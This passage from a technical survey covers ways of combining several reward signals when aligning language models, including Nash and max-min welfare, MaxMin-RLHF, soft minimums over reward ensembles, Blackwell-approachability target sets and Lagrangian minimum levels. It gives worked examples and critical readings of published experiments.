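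The two placements agree if adding a constant to all entries raises W by that constant, because the w_i then always add up to 1. This is true of weighted averages, the minimum and the Gini function with weights that add up to 1, but not of Nash welfare. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, the gradient of Nash welfare is (1/6, 3/2), which adds up to 5/3, so leaving the penalty outside has the same effect as cutting β by 40%. In the table above, the Nash weights add up to 1.004, so the placement hardly matters.

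The choice between maximising the geometric mean and maximising the sum of logarithms matters only when the penalty is outside the welfare function. Without a penalty, or with the penalty inside, both lead to the same policies, because taking the logarithm does not change which policy scores highest. In the symmetric example with the penalty outside, the geometric mean gives C a probability of 0.155, while ln R₁ + ln R₂ gives it only 0.009, because the logarithms are about four times as steep there, which makes the penalty relatively weaker.

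A drawback of the inside version is that subtracting the penalty can make an entry negative, as it does for always answering A at β = 0.1, and power means other than the average generally need non-negative entries. Xiong and Singh restrict their comparison with welfare maximisation to policies whose regularised entries are all at least zero.

### Shifting and rescaling a reward

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024; not the *Panacea* team) sets out which welfare functions depend on how each reward is measured. Among power means, only the average is unaffected by adding a different constant to each reward, and only Nash welfare is unaffected by multiplying each reward by a different positive number, so both changes affect the minimum.

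With a KL penalty, only some forms of Nash welfare are unaffected by the units of each reward. If training maximises Σ α_i ln R_i with the penalty outside, multiplying one reward by 10 only adds a constant to the objective, so the policy doesn't change. The weights are then α_i/R_i, so each reward counts relative to its own average. With the penalty inside, or with the geometric mean, rescaling one reward does change the policy. Developers therefore have to choose between an objective that doesn't depend on units and one that gives the same policy however they write the formula.

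Adding constants is the more serious problem, because comparisons don't determine the constant in each reward. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant large enough to make every expected reward positive, and note that different constants may lead to different policies. In the example with the biased reference, adding 5 to both rewards moves the Nash optimum from (0.535, 0.446) to (0.662, 0.320) in the original units. With the constant included, these rewards are about 5.7 and 5.3, a small proportional difference, so Nash welfare behaves almost like the average.

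One remedy is the Nash bargaining solution, which subtracts a "zero" level from each entry before multiplying. For a language model, the reference policy's expected reward is an obvious choice for this level, because any constant added to a reward then cancels. But this treats the reference as a fair starting point. The biased reference has expected rewards of (0.68, 0.28), and no policy's expected rewards can add up to more than 1, so if both must gain equally, they can only reach (0.70, 0.30).

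### Finding the weights for max-min

The minimum has no gradient where its lowest entries are equal, and the optimum often lies there. Its weights come from duality instead. The minimum of a vector equals its lowest weighted average over all possible weights. One can then exchange the order of maximising over policies and minimising over weights, which gives, for a single prompt,

max_π min_i S_i(π) = min_w β ln E_ref[exp(Σ w_i r_i/β)],

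where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The right-hand side is a convex function of the weights, and shifting weight from a higher expected reward to a lower one reduces it. In the example with the biased reference, it falls from 0.486 at equal weights to 0.473 at (0.445, 0.555), which is the regularised value of both rewards under the max-min policy. *MPO* (2025), a method for mixing policies that were trained for different preferences, relates max-min to the weighted sum in the same way.

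*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for agents that do not know their environment in advance. It shows that without regularisation, the right weights do not determine the right policy. In the version of the example with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best weights are 1/2 and 1/2, and the first two actions tie. An algorithm that always picks the same one gets a minimum reward of 0, while choosing between them with equal probability would give an average of 1.5 per step on each reward.

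The paper adds an entropy term that rewards randomness, which makes the best policy an exponential function of the weighted rewards. This policy chooses the first two actions with equal probability, and each probability approaches 1/2 as the entropy term shrinks. The paper uses entropy instead of a general KL penalty because the algorithm is simpler. Language-model training usually already includes a KL penalty, which breaks the tie in the same way.

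### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the max-min rule to language models trained on feedback from groups with different preferences. They argue that the smaller and more distinctive a group is, the worse a single reward model fits it. Their method learns one reward model per group without group labels. It alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices and retraining each model on its assigned users. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to increase that group's expected reward minus the KL penalty.

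Each group's share of the updates acts as its weight. As with Nash welfare, the updates have to be small. In the symmetric example at β = 0.1, training to the optimum for one group makes the other group the worst off, so the policy would flip between almost always choosing A and almost always choosing B.

In a test where GPT-2 wrote film reviews, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward gave positive but long reviews, while max-min training gave reviews that were positive and short.

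The larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of user groups with different preferences. The method sorted all the users correctly after four rounds, though it was given the number of groups. When one group in the first pair outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model, for group A and then group B. In the last column, group A is the majority.

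| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Max-min did best for group B in every pair, with no visible loss for group A. However, the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the max-min rewards from an even mix of users, which makes the middle column the fairer comparison. In that column, group B gains only 2 to 8 points. The constants in the learned rewards also partly determine which group counts as worst off.

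### Learning rewards for many parties

Zhong and colleagues study how much data a welfare-maximising policy needs when the parties' rewards are unknown. They assume that each party's reward is a linear function of d known features, and that the parties differ in only r directions, with r much smaller than d. Each of M parties supplies n comparisons. The method estimates all the rewards together and works out which rewards are still plausible for each party. It then picks the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favourable plausible rewards. Ignoring constants and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy, the loss in welfare is at most

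√[ (r² + d r² ln d / M + ln(M/δ)) / n ]

with probability 1 − δ. More parties help, because they all provide evidence about the shared directions.

The bound is the same for average, Nash and egalitarian welfare. Cousins, however, concludes that estimates of Nash welfare can be so unstable that no sample size suffices in general. The instability comes from entries near zero, where the gradient grows without limit. Zhong and colleagues add a constant that keeps every entry away from zero, but a large constant also makes Nash welfare less sensitive to inequality, as the earlier calculation showed.

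A simulation without a language model tested the method on 24 parties in three clusters, with three prompts and nine responses per prompt. Half the parties in each cluster supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. With between 150 and 3,000 comparisons per party, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each party's reward separately did. Fitting one reward to the pooled comparisons left a gap that more data did not close, even when every party had equal influence. The policies chosen for Nash welfare also had higher average and egalitarian welfare than the pooled ones.

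Their motivating example relies on policies being deterministic, which most language models are not. Half the population gives three responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons tie on every pair, whereas Nash and egalitarian welfare select the middle response. But a policy that picks the first or last response by coin toss also gives each half an expected reward of 0.5. With a KL penalty and a reference that gives each response probability 1/3, maximising the welfare of expected rewards would leave the policy at the reference, which already gives each half 0.5 and incurs no penalty. To favour the middle response, developers would have to combine the two halves' rewards for each response before taking the expectation. At β = 0.1, using the minimum of the two rewards would make the policy choose the middle response 99% of the time.

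### The soft minimum and uncertain rewards

The entries of a reward vector can also be several estimates of the same reward. Developers sometimes train a group of reward models, an ensemble, and lower the score of a response when the models disagree, since disagreement may mean that the policy has found an error to exploit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for how far to lower it. They imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the possible rewards but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst the adversary can do is reduce the response's reward to

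r̃ = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the models' estimates. This is a soft minimum. It approaches the average estimate as β grows and the lowest estimate as β goes to 0. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the existing practice of subtracting a multiple of the variance.

Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0.

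| β | Average | Soft minimum | Normal approximation | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0 |

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate much about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. They also point out that the approximation can fall below every model's estimate, as in the last row. They use the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy for simplicity, but the two need not be equal, since this one sets how much to distrust the reward models and the other controls how far the policy may move. A Bayesian version of the argument reverses both minus signs and so raises the reward of uncertain responses, which shows that the caution comes from assuming an adversary and not from uncertainty alone.

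The rule is applied to each response separately, so the adversary can choose a different faulty model for each one. If one of two models is right about every response but nobody knows which, expected-vector aggregation fits better. In the three-response example, an even mix of A and B has an expected true reward of 0.5 whichever model is right, compared with 0.4 for C.

The soft minimum, −τ ln Σ α_i exp(−R_i/τ), also works as a welfare function for expected rewards, where τ sets how closely it follows the minimum. It is smooth and concave, is defined for negative rewards, and gives the same policy whether the KL penalty is applied inside or outside the welfare function. The weights on the rewards are proportional to α_i exp(−R_i/τ). With equal α_i and τ = 0.1, it gives expected rewards of (0.501, 0.480) in the example with the biased reference, close to the (0.490, 0.490) of the exact minimum.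 It still depends on the unit of each reward and on any constant added to it.

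## Minimising the distance to a target set

A welfare function ranks every possible reward vector, but developers may find it easier to specify a target set of vectors that are good enough, such as those with an average of at least 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They then train a policy to come as close to that set as possible. Xiong and Singh use target sets to replace a non-linear welfare function with a series of weighted sums, which developers can optimise with existing methods that need little compute. Their algorithm comes from a theorem about repeated games.

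### Blackwell's approachability theorem

In 1956 David Blackwell studied repeated games in which the player's payoff in each round is a vector instead of a single number and can depend on an opponent's move. The player wants the running average of the payoffs to approach a closed convex target set, whatever the opponent does. The set is called approachable if some strategy guarantees this.

By Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a target set is approachable if and only if every half-space that contains it is approachable. A half-space is everything on one side of a line, or of a hyperplane if the vectors have more than two entries. Each half-space is easy to check because only one weighted sum of the payoffs matters. In the three-response example, with no opponent and no penalty, a player can bring both average rewards to 0.5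 by alternating between A and B. Bringing both to 0.6 is impossible, because that target lies inside the half-space z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.2 and no response has rewards that add up to more than 1.

The proof also gives a strategy, which *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) describes in two steps. After each round, the player finds the point of the target set nearest to the average payoff so far, and draws a line through that point perpendicular to the direction from the average to the point. The player then picks an action whose payoff is guaranteed to fall on the target's side of the line.

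Suppose one response scores (3, 0) and another scores (0, 1.5). Mixtures of the two then lie on the line z₁ + 2z₂ = 3. The target is a score of at least 1 on each reward.

| Round | Response chosen | Average so far | Nearest point of the target | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.75) | (1.5, 1) | (0, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | reached |

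Each round after the first solves a weighted-sum problem by picking the response that scores highest in the current direction. No single weighted sum would produce the balanced result, because it would either pick the same response every time or leave the two responses tied.

The average cannot stay far from the target for long. Write V_t for the payoff in round t, V̄_t for the average after t rounds, d_t for its distance from the target, and P for the point of the target nearest to V̄_{t−1}. Since t V̄_t = (t − 1)V̄_{t−1} + V_t, and the distance to the target is at most the distance to P,

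t² d_t² ≤ (t − 1)² d_{t−1}² + 2(t − 1)(V̄_{t−1} − P)·(V_t − P) + ‖V_t − P‖².

The middle term is zero or negative whenever V_t lands on the target's side of the line. If ‖V_t − P‖ is never larger than B, then t² d_t² grows by at most B² per round. After T rounds it is at most T B², which gives

d_T ≤ B/√T.

Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same 1/√T rate and notes that the theorem generalises von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games whose payoff is a single number.

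Much of Blackwell's theorem is unnecessary for training a language model, because there is no opponent. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) discusses Blackwell's dual condition, under which a closed convex set is approachable if, for every mixture of moves the opponent might use, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. Without an opponent, the condition requires only that some policy reaches the set. Blackwell's strategy is still useful, and in this case it is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method, applied to the squared distance to the set.

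### The algorithm for language models

Xiong and Singh apply the strategy to the regularised reward vector S(π), whose entries are E_π[r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Their target set contains every non-negative vector whose power mean is at least c:

W = { z : (Σ α_i z_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c }, with p ≤ 1.

The set is convex because power means with p ≤ 1 are concave. It also contains every vector that is at least as high in all entries as one of its members. The algorithm then works as follows:

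1. Find the best policy for the current weights, starting with equal weights.
2. Estimate its regularised reward vector.
3. Average this vector with those of all the earlier policies.
4. Find the point of W nearest to the average, and subtract the average from it. The differences are never negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become the next weights.
5. Repeat, and after T rounds return a mixture that follows one of the T policies at random for each response.

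Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture is at least as close to W as the averaged vector.

Averaging also makes the weights swing less from round to round. The example with the biased reference (probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C) shows this for β = 0.1 and an unreachable target of at least 1 on both entries. The weight on the first reward is 0.500, 0.277, 0.596, 0.436 and 0.461 in the first five rounds, and it settles at 0.455. If the algorithm used only the latest vector instead of the average, the weight in the third round would be 0.856 rather than 0.596.

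Step 1 requires a new policy in every round. If a specialised policy already exists for each reward, multi-objective decoding can produce the new policy by combining the existing ones with any weights, which is why Xiong and Singh call their method "nearly training-free".

Step 2 does not even need the reward models. By the identity behind the tilted policy, for a single prompt,

S_i(π) = β ln Z_i − β KL(π‖π_i),

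where π_i is the specialised policy for reward i. Each entry of the regularised vector is therefore the best value attainable on that reward, less a penalty for the distance from the policy that attains it. Developers can estimate the divergence from the two policies' log probabilities. Comparisons do not determine the constant β ln Z_i, so Xiong and Singh fix it through their convention that every reward has the same average under a base policy. This convention matters more here than for a weighted sum, because it helps to decide whether a policy counts as having reached level c.

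*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) applies the same approach to an agent that acts continuously, taking its weights from the direction between the average reward vector and the nearest point of the target set. The running average is the agent's actual performance over time, whereas in Xiong and Singh's algorithm it runs over rounds of optimisation and users see only the final policy. The paper objects to the usual practice of tuning fixed weights by simulation, which takes a lot of computation and does not guarantee that the chosen weights are the best.

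### Convergence rates and their assumptions

If no policy can reach the target set, let D* be the smallest distance that any policy attains. The best policy's vector then misses each half-space by at most D*, and the earlier calculation gives a distance of at most D* + B/√T, provided that every round solves its weighted-sum problem exactly. Xiong and Singh's theorem for a fixed dataset adds the error from learning the rewards. With M comparisons for each of m objectives, the excess over D* is at most of order

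m^(3/2) √(d/M) · (a factor for reward size and data coverage) + B √(m/T),

up to logarithmic terms.

Here d is the number of features in the reward model. The proof assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features and that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The factor in brackets can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and it also grows when the comparisons contain little information about some direction in feature space. More rounds shrink only the second term, so a developer with too few comparisons gains little from them.

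The online version collects new comparisons in every round, and its error again falls as 1/√T. The constant factor depends polynomially on exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The offline version guards against errors by choosing the policy that looks best under pessimistic reward estimates. The online version instead uses optimistic estimates, so that the policy explores responses whose quality is still uncertain.

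Paxton cautions that Blackwell's guarantee does not hold for neural network policies, and that the approach is not mainstream practice. A network may be unable to represent the best policy for some weights, or training may fail to find it. Either failure can leave a vector outside its half-space, and averaging over more rounds will not remove an error that recurs in every round.

### When a shorter distance means higher welfare

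Minimising the distance to W maximises the welfare function −d(z, W), where z is a reward vector. This function usually differs from the one that defines W. It is concave because W is convex, and it never falls when an entry of z rises because W contains every vector above any of its members. By the argument from the previous section, if W cannot be reached, the best policy is the tilted policy for weights proportional to the entries of P − S(π), where P is now the point of W nearest to S(π).

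For p = 1, the two welfare functions agree. The boundary of W is then a flat surface perpendicular to α, and the distance from a vector z below it is (c − Σ α_i z_i)/‖α‖, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the weighted sum. This requires c to be at least the highest attainable weighted sum, and high enough that the nearest point has no negative entries. The direction then equals α in every round, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary training on a weighted sum.

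For other values of p, minimising the distance yields the welfare-maximising policy if c equals c*, the highest welfare that any policy attains, because W then touches the set of attainable vectors exactly where welfare is highest. At any other c, minimising the distance can yield a different policy. On the front z₁ + 2z₂ = 3 from the earlier example, the best point under the max-min rule is (1, 1), so c* = 1. If c > 1, the point of the front nearest to the target is instead the foot of the perpendicular from the corner (c, c). The last column gives Xiong and Singh's proven upper bound on the loss, (√m + 1)|c* − c|.

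| Level c | Vector selected | Lower reward | Loss compared with max-min | Proved limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.41 |
| 1.1 | (1.04, 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | any with both rewards at least 0.8 | 0.8 or more | up to 0.2 | 0.48 |

If c is too high, the method gives up some of the lower reward for a larger gain in the other, which a developer who chose the max-min rule wanted to avoid. If c is too low, for example 0.8, every point of the front between (0.8, 1.1) and (1.4, 0.8) has a distance of zero. So would a third response that scores (0.8, 0.8), although (1, 1) dominates it. Once the average enters the set, the direction is zero and the algorithm stops pushing the rewards higher. That may suit a developer who regards 0.8 as good enough.

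The limit in the last column is loose. When c is above c*, Xiong and Singh's proof gives the smaller factor √m − 1, which lowers the limit at c = 2 from 2.41 to 0.41. With either factor, the loss vanishes as c approaches c*, but a developer cannot calculate the limit without knowing c*.

With a KL penalty, the weights also change with c. The table uses the max-min target in the example with the biased reference at β = 0.1.

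| Level c | Weights found | Expected rewards | Lower regularised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.473 (equal to c*) | 0.445, 0.555 | (0.490, 0.490) | 0.473 |
| 1 | 0.455, 0.545 | (0.537, 0.444) | 0.431 |
| 2 | 0.467, 0.533 | (0.590, 0.391) | 0.383 |
| 5 | 0.482, 0.518 | (0.652, 0.330) | 0.324 |
| Very large | 0.500, 0.500 | (0.721, 0.263) | 0.258 |

The bottom row is the policy for the plain average. Under a max-min target, each reward's weight is proportional to its shortfall from c, and when c is huge, all the shortfalls are nearly equal. Other power means also turn into weighted sums as c grows. The limiting weights are proportional to the entries of the vector closest to zero whose power mean is 1, which are themselves proportional to α_i^(1/(2−p)). With p = 0.5 and α = (0.1, 0.9), the weights are about 0.19 and 0.81. A developer who sets an ambitious target to be safe therefore removes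 most of the concern for balance that motivated a non-linear rule.

For max-min targets, one run of the algorithm gives bounds on c* that can be used to improve c. Suppose a run with c above c* ends at the smallest attainable distance D. The lowest of the m rewards it reached is a lower bound on c*, since c* is the highest minimum reward any policy can attain. The max-min policy falls short of c by at most c − c* on each reward, so its distance is at most √m (c − c*). D can be no larger than this, so c* is at most c − D/√m. On the front z₁ + 2z₂ = 3, a run with c = 2 ends at a distance of 1.34, which places c* between 0.8 and 1.051. A second run with c = 1.051 narrows this to between 0.990 and 1.003. In practice, sampling error and imperfect training would make these bounds less exact, but a second or third run takes little compute when decoding replaces training.

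### Several groups: consensus and malfare

Groups of users may share the same criteria but differ in how much each one matters, how much they care about balance, and what they consider good enough. Xiong and Singh give each group n its own target set W⁽ⁿ⁾, with its own weights, exponent and level, and define two goals.

Consensus means minimising the distance to the intersection of the sets, which contains the vectors that satisfy every group. Malfare means measuring the distance to each group's set separately and minimising

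( Σ_n ζ_n d(S(π), W⁽ⁿ⁾)^(2q) )^(1/(2q)),

where ζ_n is the weight on group n and q is a positive whole number. Cousins, whose axioms for power means appeared in the previous section, uses the word malfare for a single measure of the harm that people suffer. A larger q puts more emphasis on the group whose target is furthest away.

The intersection of the groups' target sets may be unreachable even if each set is reachable on its own. Suppose the front is z₁ + 2z₂ = 3, group 1 requires only z₁ ≥ 2, and group 2 requires only z₂ ≥ 1. A policy with reward vector (2, 0.5) satisfies group 1 and one with (1, 1) satisfies group 2, but satisfying both requires at least (2, 1), which lies beyond the front. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated games, where a player may be able to approach each of several sets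 but not all of them at once.

In this example, the consensus goal gives (1.8, 0.6), which leaves group 1 short by 0.2 and group 2 by 0.4. Malfare with equal group weights and q = 1 gives the same point, because the two groups' requirements concern different rewards. As q grows, the malfare solution moves towards (1.67, 0.67), where both groups fall short by a third. With q = 1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the solution is (1.94, 0.53), which favours group 1. The consensus goal has no group weights, so it cannot reflect one group having four times as many members.

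A group can gain by overstating what it needs. If group 2 demands 3 instead of 1, the nearest point of the front becomes (1, 1). Group 2 then receives the reward of 1 that it needed, and group 1's reward falls from 1.8 to 1. Developers who ask groups for their target levels would need a way to check the answers, or would have to set the levels themselves.

For consensus, the convergence rate is the one given above. For malfare, the part of the guarantee that depends on the number of rounds T falls only as T^(−1/(2q)). Halving it takes 4 times as many rounds at q = 1 and 64 times as many at q = 3, so the guarantee weakens as developers raise q to put more emphasis on the worst-off group. This holds in both the offline and online versions.

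The online version also estimates the weights each group gives the criteria. Labellers see two responses, name the criterion on which they notice the greatest difference, and say which response is better on it. Xiong and Singh assume that the probability of naming criterion i is proportional to exp(α_i |Δr_i|), where α_i is the group's weight on that criterion and Δr_i is the difference in reward. Suppose two responses differ by 2 on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness. A group with equal weights would name helpfulness 62% of the time, and a group with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would name it 40% of the time. The rewards have to differ enough to reveal the weights, so the theorem assumes a minimum average gap on every criterion between responses from the best policy and those from the reference.

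Xiong and Singh justify this kind of feedback by pointing out that people often find it easier to judge one aspect of a response than to judge it overall. But the aspects labellers notice may not be the ones they value most. For example, they may spot humour more easily than a subtle factual error, even if they care far more about accuracy.

### Experiments with Llama 2

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B, using existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They first fine-tuned the model on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness to obtain the reference policy, then trained one specialised policy per reward with PPO. The results below come from the paper's February 2025 version, before it appeared at ICML that July.

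The tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorems. It runs for seven rounds, estimates each reward vector from 100 samples, and uses multi-objective decoding for the weighted-sum problems. It also averages the directions instead of the reward vectors, which Xiong and Singh say can be more stable. The convergence theorems do not cover averaging the directions. Even for the original algorithm, they guarantee only that the distance after seven rounds is within about 0.38B of the best possible.

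The first experiment used p = 0.5 and compared the method with rewarded soups, with multi-objective decoding at fixed weights α, and with reinforcement learning on the non-linear combination of the rewards. The table shows the distance from the reward vector to the target set, so lower is better. The target level was 0.5 when the rewards were harmlessness and helpfulness, and 1.3 when they were harmlessness and humour.

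| Rewards | Weights α | Xiong and Singh | Decoding, fixed weights | Soups | Direct combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |
| Harmless, humour | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 0.362 | 1.767 |
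| | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 2.011 |
| | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.882 | 1.970 |
| | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.860 | 2.411 |
| | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.396 | 0.391 | 2.068 |

The method came closest to the target set in nine of the ten rows, often by a wide margin for harmlessness and helpfulness. For harmlessness and humour, its distance was within 0.006 of that of fixed-weight decoding in three of the five rows, and slightly larger in one of those three.

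Decoding at fixed weights is the most informative comparison, because the new method also produces its policies by decoding and differs only in how it chooses the weights. But the new method can try seven sets of weights and measure the distance after each, while the fixed-weight version uses only one set, which was not chosen for this target. A fairer test would try seven sets with ordinary decoding too and keep the best.

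The direct combination did worst in nine of the ten rows, but it was trained to maximise the average of each response's power mean, whereas the table scores the expected reward vector. As the three-response example showed, these goals can lead to opposite policies, so a large distance does not mean that training failed. Xiong and Singh offer another explanation. Power means need non-negative rewards, so they replaced negative rewards with zero, and a reward stuck at zero gives the model no signal about how to improve. Both effects may have contributed.

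A second experiment compared the method with MaxMin-RLHF, using target levels of 1.5 for harmlessness and humour and 0.5 for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Rewards | MaxMin-RLHF | Xiong and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, humour | (1.530, 1.146) | (1.097, 1.297) |
| Harmless, helpful | (−0.135, 0.393) | (0.034, 0.497) |

Xiong and Singh describe their results as "stable and better" performance, but this is true only for harmlessness and helpfulness, where their reward vector dominates that of MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF has the higher minimum, 1.146 compared with 1.097. It is also closer to the target set, at a distance of 0.35 compared with 0.45, even though the new method is designed to minimise that distance. A target set that is too high for the max-min rule cannot explain the new method's greater distance, which must come from the few rounds, the small samples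 or the approximate decoding.

The last experiment had two groups and the consensus goal. One group used a power mean with p = 0.5 and the same levels as in the first experiment. The other used the minimum, with a level of 1 for the pair harmlessness and humour and a level of 0 for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness. The baseline was a variant of MaxMin-RLHF, and the table again shows distances.

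| Weights α | Harmless, humour: consensus | Harmless, humour: baseline | Harmless, helpful: consensus | Harmless, helpful: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.408 | 0.992 | 0.230 | 1.073 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.577 | 1.171 | 0.052 | 0.123 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.015 | 0.261 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.619 | 1.342 | 0.067 | 0.204 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.406 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

The consensus method came closer to the target set than the baseline in seven of the ten comparisons. In the other three, the baseline was closer by 0.06 to 0.28. The baseline's results vary widely, perhaps because its training reward contains neither group's target level. For each response, the training reward is the lowest of three numbers: the two rewards and a weighted sum of their square roots.

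The experiment on harmlessness and helpfulness hardly tests consensus. The second group requires only that neither reward be negative, and the first group's target set already excludes negative rewards. The intersection of the two target sets is therefore the first group's set, and the distances match those in the single-group experiment to within 0.001.

The results for harmlessness and humour roughly indicate the error in these figures. The intersection lies inside the first group's set, so no vector can be closer to the intersection than to that set. Yet with equal weights, the consensus run ended 0.708 from the intersection, while the single-group run ended 0.720 from the first group's set. Either the single-group run missed a better policy, or the estimates are off by about 0.01. In both cases, differences of a few thousandths between this method and fixed-weight decoding are too small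 to count as evidence for either. The reported distances also do not show how far each policy moved from the reference.

In all these experiments, someone must choose the exponent, the weights and the level beforehand. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe work at Carnegie Mellon University that relaxes this requirement. One project builds a small portfolio of policies such that, for any of a wide range of aggregation rules, at least one policy is nearly optimal. Decision-makers can then compare a few policies without committing to a formula. Another project learns a collection of reward functions instead of combining people's preferences into a single reward. The reward functions disagree in roughly the same proportions as the annotators, so if 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, about 70% of the reward functions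 do too. Each reward function yields its own policy, and a provider can sample among these policies or show users several answers when opinions differ.

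## Minimum levels and separate KL budgets for each objective

A developer may know how harmless a model has to be without knowing what weight on harmlessness will achieve it. The developer can maximise one reward subject to minimum levels for the others, or give each objective a KL budget, which limits how far that objective can move the policy in one training step. In both cases the algorithm computes the weights during training.

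### Lagrange multipliers as weights

Let r₁ be the reward to maximise, and let b_j be the minimum for the expected value of each other reward r_j:

maximise E_π[r₁] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E_π[r_j] ≥ b_j for j = 2, …, m.

The Lagrangian moves the minimums into the objective, each with a multiplier λ_j ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E_π[r₁] + Σ λ_j (E_π[r_j] − b_j) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

For fixed multipliers this is a weighted sum with weights 1, λ₂, …, λ_m, apart from a constant. The best policy is therefore the tilted policy

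π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( [r₁(y) + Σ λ_j r_j(y)] / β ).

Substituting this policy into L gives, for a single prompt,

g(λ) = β ln E_ref[exp((r₁ + Σ λ_j r_j)/β)] − Σ λ_j b_j.

For any policy that meets all the minimums, the multiplier terms in L are never negative, so g(λ) is an upper bound on the objective that policy can achieve. Minimising g gives the tightest such bound. Since g is convex and its slope in λ_j is E_{π_λ}[r_j] − b_j, minimising it raises λ_j while reward j is below its minimum. If reward j is above its minimum, λ_j falls until the surplus or the multiplier reaches zero. If the policy exceeds a minimum at the solution, that minimum therefore has a multiplier of zero and does not affect the policy.

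*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that the bound is exact under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to exceed every minimum. The optimal policy is then unique, and with one minimum, finding it only requires searching for a single multiplier. If no policy can meet the minimums, the multipliers grow without limit, whereas minimising the distance to a target set would still produce a policy.

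The table shows results with a minimum on the second reward, in the example with the biased reference (probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C) at β = 0.1.

| Minimum for the second reward | Multiplier λ | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.999, 0.000) |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | (0.895, 0.100) |
| 0.3 | 1.023 | (0.693, 0.300) |
| 0.5 | 1.111 | (0.493, 0.500) |

Raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the policy across much of the front, but the multiplier rises only from 0.88 to 1.11, a range that a developer guessing at weights could easily miss. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best penalised value of the first reward falls as the minimum rises. For example, raising the minimum from 0.3 to 0.31 lowers that value by about 0.01.

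The weights now add up to 1 + λ instead of 1, which weakens the penalty. A minimum of 0.3 gives the same policy as weights of 0.494 and 0.506 with β = 0.049, about half the stated value.

### Safe RLHF

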